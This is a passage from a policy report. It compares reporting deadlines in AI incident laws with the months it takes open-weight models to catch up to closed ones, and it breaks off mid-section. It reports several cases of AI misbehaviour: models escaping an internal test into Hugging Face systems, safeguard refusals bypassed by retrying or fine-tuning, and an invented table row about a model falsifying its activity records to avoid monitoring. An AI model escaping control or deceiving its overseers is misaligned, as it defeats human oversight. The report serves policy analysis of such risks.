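# Reporting deadlines in AI incident laws compared with the speed of open-weight diffusion

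## What is being compared: reporting deadlines and the open-weight lag

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers of advanced AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority within hours or days. One purpose of these laws is early warning. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that prompt reports help the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when threatening capabilities emerge (text from the online archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

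Such a warning is useful only for a while. The most capable models are usually available only through the companies that made them. Some months later, another developer releases a model of similar ability that anyone can download, and from then on nobody controls who has that ability. Whether a report can help anyone prepare therefore depends on how long downloadable models take to catch up and on the reporting deadline, which is the longest time a law allows between the event that starts the clock and the report.

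### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. People can use a closed model only through services its developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides access more finely, from models that no outsider can access to models published with all their data and code. It also notes that "open source" is the wrong term for most downloadable models, because their developers do not publish the training code and data.

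Open weights let researchers examine the model directly, small organisations adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised task, and anyone with confidential data run it without sending that data to another company. But a developer cannot take a release back, which is the drawback that matters for timing.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting platform can delist a model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to casual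 misuse. But people who have stored or rehosted a copy still have it, and a corrected version helps only if they install it.

Safeguards are also much weaker once the weights are public. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse and ban users. All of this happens on the developer's own servers, so someone who runs the model elsewhere simply leaves it out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, but further training on a small set of examples, known as fine-tuning, can change them again. Fewer than 100 examples have been enough to undo techniques designed to resist such tampering, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Sometimes not even that is necessary. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave hacking tasks to the Chinese open-weight model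 DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times, as they describe in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Not every user has to modify the model themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a single modified copy can spread to many people, though the largest models still take expertise to run and alter.

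Developers can partly address this before release by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues review mixed results. Filtering has sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Whether filtering works for hacking is an open question, because attack and defence draw on much the same skills. An open-weight model might therefore match a closed one in general ability but lack a particular dangerous skill, in which case the lag for that skill is longer than the general figure suggests.

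### What an incident report could warn of

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm, or that could have caused harm but did not (a near miss). It distinguishes incidents from "issues", which are flaws in a system that have not yet led to any event. An incident report is an account of an incident, sent to a body with some responsibility for it.

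Near misses are usually far more common than harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Yet mandatory reporting in other industries generally covers only severe cases. Each law's trigger, the legal definition an event must meet before a report is required, determines how much evidence about near misses an authority receives.

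A report might describe a problem that matters only locally, such as a hole in one company's security, or it might show that a model can do something nobody knew it could do. The second kind matters to everyone, since other models will presumably be able to do it too. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal based on interviews with 66 experts, lists steps that defenders could take on learning of a dangerous capability. They could use the model itself to find and repair weak points in critical infrastructure, ask DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders more strictly, or alert other governments. The proposal makes these steps conditional on attackers either not knowing of the capability or not having access to a model that has it. An open-weight release of such a model gives attackers that access.

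Others have already described the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls it an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. AISI calls it a preparation time and measured it for hacking at four to seven months in mid-2026. Both mean the whole lag, which a defender with access to the best closed models can use from the start, whereas a defender who waits for an incident report has only the time left when the report arrives.

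### The sequence of events and the formula

Six things have to happen, and each takes time.

1. A closed model with a new capability appears. Call this day 0.
2. An incident occurs I days later.
3. The developer discovers the incident after a further D days, the detection delay.
4. The developer files a report R days after the discovery.
5. The recipient takes S days to pass the information to someone who can act on it.
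6. On day L, where L is the open-weight lag, an open-weight model matches the capability.

Preparation time, in the narrower sense that matters for reporting, is the time between the fifth event and the sixth:

**preparation time = L − (I + D + R + S)**

If a defence takes N days to put in place, the warning is in time when the preparation time is at least N days. A negative preparation time means the open-weight model arrived before the warning.

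A reporting deadline caps only R. In California the ordinary limit is 15 days from discovery, but SB 53 sets no deadline for discovering an incident. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are similar. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), their deadlines start when a provider becomes aware of a possible serious incident and finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. California sets no fixed limit on S either. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, "may" transmit them to other authorities, and SB 53 sets no date for doing so.

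In an invented example, L is 120 days, I is 30, D is 45, R is 15 and S is 10. The first four steps after the model appears take 100 days, leaving 20. The table holds L, I and S constant and varies D and R.

| Invented case | D | R | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 days | 15 days | 20 days |
| Faster report | 45 days | 3 days | 32 days |
| Report within a day | 45 days | 1 day | 34 days |
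| Faster detection | 10 days | 15 days | 55 days |
| Slow detection | 90 days | 15 days | −25 days |
| Slow detection, report within a day | 90 days | 1 day | −11 days |

Because the formula only adds and subtracts, cutting a day from the detection delay D gains as much time as cutting a day from R. But eliminating R would gain only 15 days in this example, while eliminating D would gain 45, and D could easily be larger because no deadline limits it. Once D reaches 80 days, no time is left even if the report is filed at the moment of discovery.

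A shorter deadline still helps in cases that are already close. If a defence takes 30 days, it is 10 days late in the starting case, and cutting R to 3 days would be enough to make it ready in time. If the defence takes 60 days, even instant reporting would leave only 35, and the ordinary 15-day report would be in time only if the developer detected the incident within 5 days. Real values of N vary widely between kinds of defence.

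Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, arrives at a related condition from the other direction, by asking when it pays to give selected defenders a model before the public gets it. Protection must be in place at a time T_P that comes before both T_S, when sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute by any route, and τ, the date of public release:

**T_P < min(T_S, τ)**

In Commey's analysis, defenders have the model from day 0. In the reporting case, they start work only after I + D + R + S days, so T_P becomes I + D + R + S + N. Commey also treats T_P and T_S as random, which is more realistic than the fixed figures above because nobody knows L on the day a report arrives.

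The condition also shows why L is only a rough stand-in for the date that matters to defenders. A state agency or a rich criminal group may not have to wait until day L for an open-weight release, because it can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or train its own model on a closed model's outputs. A small group may need longer than L, because it may be able to download a model but not run it. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run that model. Toner also raises the possibility that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case attackers would not need a new release.

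Like L, N can vary. Commey argues that keeping a model closed can slow poorly funded defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. A hospital that learns of a new kind of attack but cannot use the model that discovered it may take longer to protect itself. A long lag helps such defenders less than its length in days implies.

### When the incident comes before the release

I can be negative, because developers use and test models internally before releasing them, and incidents happen then too. If day 0 is the release and the incident occurred 20 days earlier, I is −20. With the other invented numbers unchanged, there are 70 days of preparation instead of 20. Reports about internal models could therefore be the most valuable. SB 53 covers them, since a report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

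This arithmetic is less certain, however, for internal models that are never released, because AISI measures the lag between release dates. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) stated that the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release. For such a model, day 0 has to be the release date of a later closed model of comparable ability, which nobody knows when the incident occurs. The usual lag may also not hold after that release, since open-weight developers may have been working towards the same capability all along.

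### A report concerns an event, the lag concerns a capability

The formula assumes that the report tells its readers something about what the model can do, but often it need not. For example, if thieves copied a model's weights and someone was injured as a result, that would be a critical safety incident, which is the trigger for reporting under SB 53. The police would want to know about it, but the report might contain nothing new about the model's abilities. A defender preparing for the next open-weight release would then learn little from it, however early it came.

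A Californian report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could use that statement to explain what the model turned out to be capable of, but the listed requirements don't oblige it to do so, or to say how close other models might be.

Some events do reveal a capability. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models could find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems when safeguards were insufficient. It added that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". Defenders could act on this kind of information.

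An incident report helps only if it adds to what people already know. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model. If that summary already describes the dangerous skill, defenders can start work on the day of release, and an incident only confirms the danger. Incident reports matter most when the assessments missed something or the model is still internal.

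One way around the problem is to report capabilities directly, without waiting for an event, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes. California has a limited version of this. The portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page accepts incident reports and confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks that large developers see in the internal use of their models. The summaries don't require an incident, but they are due only every three months by default, and a developer may set another reasonable schedule.

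## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

Measurements published in 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two to ten months. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers tested and how close a score they accepted as a match. For hacking, the dangerous ability with the best evidence, the estimates range from four to seven months.

### Epoch AI's estimate for general ability

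The research organisation Epoch AI compares AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability built from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points.

The calculation behind the four months has four steps.

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
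2. Look back through the models that have led the index, and find the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. Count the days between that date and the day in question.
4. Average the counts over the whole period.

"Significantly better" needs a definition because ECI scores are estimates that would change slightly with a different selection of benchmark results. The researchers accounted for this uncertainty with bootstrap resampling. Many times over, they drew results at random from the full collection, with replacement, and recalculated every model's score. Each draw could include some results more than once and leave others out. If the open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, they treated it as having plausibly caught up.

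This test is lenient because an open-weight model can lose 19 out of 20 comparisons and still count as a match. The average lag rose from four months to six when the researchers instead required the open-weight model's central ECI estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 illustrates the difference between the strict and lenient tests. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. On the strict test, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro, so it was at least five months behind. But it scored less than two points below Gemini 3 Pro, and the uncertainty interval around its score ran from 148.4 to 159.3. The lenient test could well count Gemini 3 Pro as matched too, which would shorten the lag.

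The gap in points suggests that open-weight models may trail by more than four months. Epoch AI compares the gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval of 7 to 11) to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years, from January 2023, and the later one covers only five months.

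Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag using different data. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla fitted trends to those results and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, with the best closed models able to complete tasks 1.74 times as long. It also recorded an ECI gap of five points on 1 September 2026, compared with the spring average of eight, so the gap changes over time.

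### Tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking cryptography. Eighteen suit a technically minded beginner, and eight need someone with at least ten years of experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

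The strongest open-weight model in these tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the second kind of test, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One such attack requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for hacking even when new.

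AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks, partly because it has only a few. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If planning is the obstacle, a general improvement in planning could shorten the lag without any new hacking knowledge.

The same institute had earlier tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025 and found them 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, so the lag on hacking had narrowed.

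The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise places the model's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2, so it was about two months further behind overall than in hacking.

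GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models of its own time on ExploitBench. In this benchmark, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and they score points for each stage they reach. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Both closed models had come out only about two months before GLM-5.2.

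A later estimate looks less favourable to open-weight models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used a version of the ECI restricted to hacking and found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind closed models.

Part of the difference may come from the date from which the lag was counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the result as a comparison between "today's" best open-weight model and the closed models of six to seven months ago. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so the model was two months old in October. If the lag was counted back from October, it was four to five months at release, which is about what the British and American tests found for GLM-5.2.

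### Lag at release and lag on a later day

The newest figures come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another scale for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded the open model's score and the day the weights became public.

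Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Of two older releases, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was 130.

A daily average like Epoch AI's includes the days between open-weight releases, so it is longer than the lag on release days. The release-day lag matters more to defenders because the capability becomes available to everyone that day.

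Defenders may have longer than the measured lag, because closed models improve in jumps and the first one to exceed an open-weight model's score may exceed it by a wide margin. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. That closed model may have scored higher, in which case it had still not been matched after 64 days.

GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI in August 2025, and the first open-weight model to score higher was Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had come within a tenth of a point of GPT-5's score two weeks before that. There would have been more time to act on a warning about something GPT-5 could do than the four-month average implies, if the danger depended on GPT-5's full ability. If less ability was enough, an earlier open-weight model might already have had it.

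### Public and private benchmarks

The longest lags appear on private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret. A 2026 comparison using eight private and nine public benchmarks took a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open-weight model reaching it. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on the public ones.

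One likely reason is that developers can tune a model towards a test they can see, or fail to remove its questions from the training data. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, and lists it as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

GLM-5.2's programming results fit that explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had put GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that the model could not have seen in training.

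Public benchmarks can also be too easy. On one public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. Scores this close to the maximum are no longer useful for distinguishing the models, and any lag calculated from them will look short.

The private figures may be somewhat too high. People who run a private test on an open-weight model often use an outside hosting company to keep the questions from the developer, and some hosts run the models less well than the developer does. OpenAI has also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark. Both problems would lengthen the apparent lag. But the lag in practical use could be even longer than the private benchmarks suggest, because most real work resembles a test nobody has trained for, and closed developers have more paying customers to learn from.

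A single model's measured lag can depend on the choice of tests. Raschka's figure of 71 days runs from the release of GPT-4o to that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* averages four benchmarks per period, rescaled to the best result of that period. It dates open models' match with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo to the same Llama release, and their match with GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, a lag of seven months.

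The sources also disagree on the trend. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and grew afterwards. AISI found that the gap was narrowing. Both could be right if open-weight developers narrowed the gap in hacking but fell further behind elsewhere, and CAISI's separate figures for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. Mozilla found that the length of task that models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, the lag on long tasks would keep shrinking.

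### Which estimate suits a dangerous capability

A direct test of a dangerous capability is better evidence about it than a general index. The ECI combines mathematics, science, programming and much else, so a model's lag on the index can grow or shrink by months with no change in its hacking ability. The four-to-seven-month figure is therefore the most suitable for hacking. It comes from direct tests by a body with no model of its own to promote, and the American results for the same model support it.

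No comparable measurement exists for biological or chemical weapons. AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. The general lag is the only estimate available for these weapons, and it could be too long or too short.

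The choice between the lenient and the strict test depends on which mistake would do more harm. A buyer who wants an open-weight model as good as last year's closed one should prefer the strict test. A hospital preparing for attacks is worse off if the capability arrives earlier than expected than if it arrives later, so it has reason to plan for the short end of the range, around four months for hacking.

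There are two further reasons to lean that way. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The tests also compare the models' full abilities, whereas the public gets closed models with safeguards. CAISI switched off the outer layer of those safeguards when it measured Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an attack on any of ten ExploitBench tasks. A weaker open-weight model that complies could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed model that refuses, in which case the danger starts to spread before open-weight models catch up.

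### The deadlines as shares of the lag

Incident laws set deadlines of 15 days, 72 hours and 24 hours, among others. The table shows each deadline as a share of the open-weight lag, assuming 30.4 days per month.

| Lag | Days | 15 days | 72 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 | 23% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average; short end for hacking) | 122 | 12% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
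| 6 months (Epoch AI's strict test) | 183 | 8% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 7 months (long end for hacking) | 213 | 7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 10 months (long end on private benchmarks) | 304 | 5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

For hacking, therefore, a 15-day deadline takes up 7% to 12% of the lag, and a 72-hour deadline at most 2.5%. The lag itself is uncertain by about 90 days (the difference between four and seven months), which is six times the longest of the three deadlines.

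These shares apply if the reporting period starts on the day the closed model is released. If it starts on day 60 of a 122-day lag, a 15-day period takes up 24% of the remaining 62 days.

### Unreleased models and the cost of running open ones

All of these estimates measure the lag from closed models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. The time from when a company first has a capability to when it spreads in an open-weight model is longer than the published lag, but outsiders do not know by how much.

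The release date is harder to determine when a model first goes to a limited group. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. A count that begins with general availability would miss the weeks or months when those defenders were already using the model.

Once a model's weights are released, not everyone who downloads them can run the model. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. CAISI ran a compressed version on specialised data-centre processors. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, which makes it almost four times as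 large.

Paying a company to host a model is much easier than owning the hardware. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could afford about 70 of its runs for the price of one with Opus. These prices do not apply to users who want complete privacy, because a hosting company could watch what its customers do, so those users have to rent or buy the machines themselves.

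People limited to a home computer wait longer for comparable models. In an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year. Defenders might therefore have up to a year to prepare for misuse by individuals, but they should plan on the shorter figures for a criminal group with some money.

### Whether the next leap will spread as fast

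A lag can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Nobody yet knows how long open-weight models will take to close this 31-point gap. Past lags are evidence, but they cover only the advances that open-weight developers managed to match.

AISI says its estimate covers progress up to February 2026 and is not a prediction of how soon open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. A single release can move the closed frontier a long way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend. Its predecessor,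 Fable 5.1, had scored 166, so one new version added eight points, as much as the average gap between open and closed models that spring.

When AI abilities grow exponentially, the absolute difference between closed and open-weight models grows even if the lag in months stays constant. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that the length of hacking task that AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as the best open-weight ones can. The difference was an hour or two in early 2026, when closed models could complete three-hour tasks, and it will be a day or more once they can complete tasks of several days.

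### Training compute

Epoch AI's estimates give only limited support to the idea that open-weight developers fall behind for lack of computing power. The table lists the number of operations used to train several leading open-weight models and the models' ECI scores. The GLM-5 figure comes from a separate rough calculation.

| Open-weight model | Release | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
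| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | about 6.8 × 10^24 | 146.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | no score |

The calculation for GLM-5 uses a common rule of thumb, in which training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of training data. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens:

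**6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24**

This leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's behaviour and skills, often by having it practise tasks.

From August 2025 to January 2026, the best score in the table rose by more than seven points while compute hardly changed. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates used 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about eleven times as many as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than any model in the table, yet it scores well below every model there that has a score.

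There is less published information about later models. According to noze, Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model, so the initial training run did not grow between those two versions. Kimi K3's total size is not enough to estimate its training compute, because the rule uses the number of active parameters and the amount of training data.

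California's SB 53 begins to apply to a developer at 10^26 training operations. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, so its initial training run would have needed more than 400 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, about 15 times what Z.ai used for GLM-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the table by compute, used about a tenth of the threshold amount. An open-weight developer can therefore come within months of the best closed models while its training runs stay far below the threshold.

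## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so they would miss the same events. They differ mainly in when a report is due and who receives it.

### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes later.

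SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report incidents, but its civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large ones. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Few developers publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders cannot be sure whom the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* puts the number of companies at about five to eight, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

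### What counts as a critical safety incident

Part of the definition rests on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also be doing one of the following:

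- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, an event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four descriptions.

1. Weight theft or tampering: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
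2. Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control: a frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

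The exclusion for evaluations covers only deception, and only when the evaluation was meant to provoke it. If a model injures someone during a test, the developer cannot use the exclusion to avoid reporting the injury.

The invented events below show how the definition works.

| Invented event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Weight theft counts only if it results in death or injury |
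| Thieves copy the weights and use them to disrupt a hospital, injuring one patient | Yes | One injury is enough |
| A model escapes its developer's control and does $5 million of damage, but injures nobody | Probably not | Loss of control requires an injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion |
| A criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not | A human supervised the attack |
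| A model falsifies its activity records during ordinary work to avoid monitoring | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception does not require any harm |
| A model does the same in a test of its hacking skill | Yes, on the same condition | The test was not meant to provoke deception |
| A model does the same in a test meant to provoke deception | No | The exclusion applies |

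For anyone preparing for open-weight models, the most serious omission is criminal cyberattacks, because criminal hacking is the danger with the best measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53's definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large, and a criminal who misuses a closed model is likely to give it instructions. An attack might still qualify if the criminal set a goal and left the model to work unsupervised for hours, since SB 53 does not explain how much supervision is "meaningful". Expert-level help with weapons, by contrast, counts even if a human asked for it.

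Deception is also the only category that can include near misses. Earlier versions of the bill covered more of them. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed changes intended to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of incident to events that caused harm. The amendments made the reporting duty clearer and lighter but removed cases in which a warning could come before anyone was hurt.

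SB 53's whistleblower section has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. It also includes weight theft that damages property, and the model need not be a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees are protected when they report a catastrophic danger, but it does not widen the developer's own duty to report.

### The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, but does not define discovery. A developer might count from the day an employee noticed something wrong, or from the day, perhaps weeks later, when an investigation confirmed that the event qualified as a critical safety incident. Cal OES's reading of such terms could also matter outside the state. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing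 SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

The synopsis of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis wrongly gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, although the detailed part of the same document correctly gives 15 days from discovery. If a developer takes 45 days to discover an incident, its report is due on day 60. Under the synopsis's wording, the report would be due on day 15, 30 days before the developer discovered the incident.

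If the developer finds that a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This need not be Cal OES, but can be another authority with jurisdiction, such as a police force or public safety agency. Brookings mentions only Cal OES when it describes the two deadlines, which makes the 24-hour notice look like a faster version of the same report.

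A developer could call the police in the city where people are in danger and send nothing to Cal OES until day 15. The 15-day rule covers "any critical safety incident", so presumably the developer must still report to Cal OES after calling the police. But the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, and the text does not explain how the two rules interact.

The 24-hour rule is useful for an evacuation or an arrest, but much less useful to people preparing for an open-weight release, because a local police force has no particular reason to assess what other models will soon be able to do.

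The 24-hour deadline applies only if a critical safety incident has occurred, so danger alone does not trigger it. For every category except deception, that means somebody or something has already been harmed. If a developer finds that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody has tried to make one with it, neither deadline applies. The finding might appear in the risk summaries that large developers publish when they release a model or send to Cal OES about internal use, but those summaries follow a different timetable.

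### What happens to a report after filing

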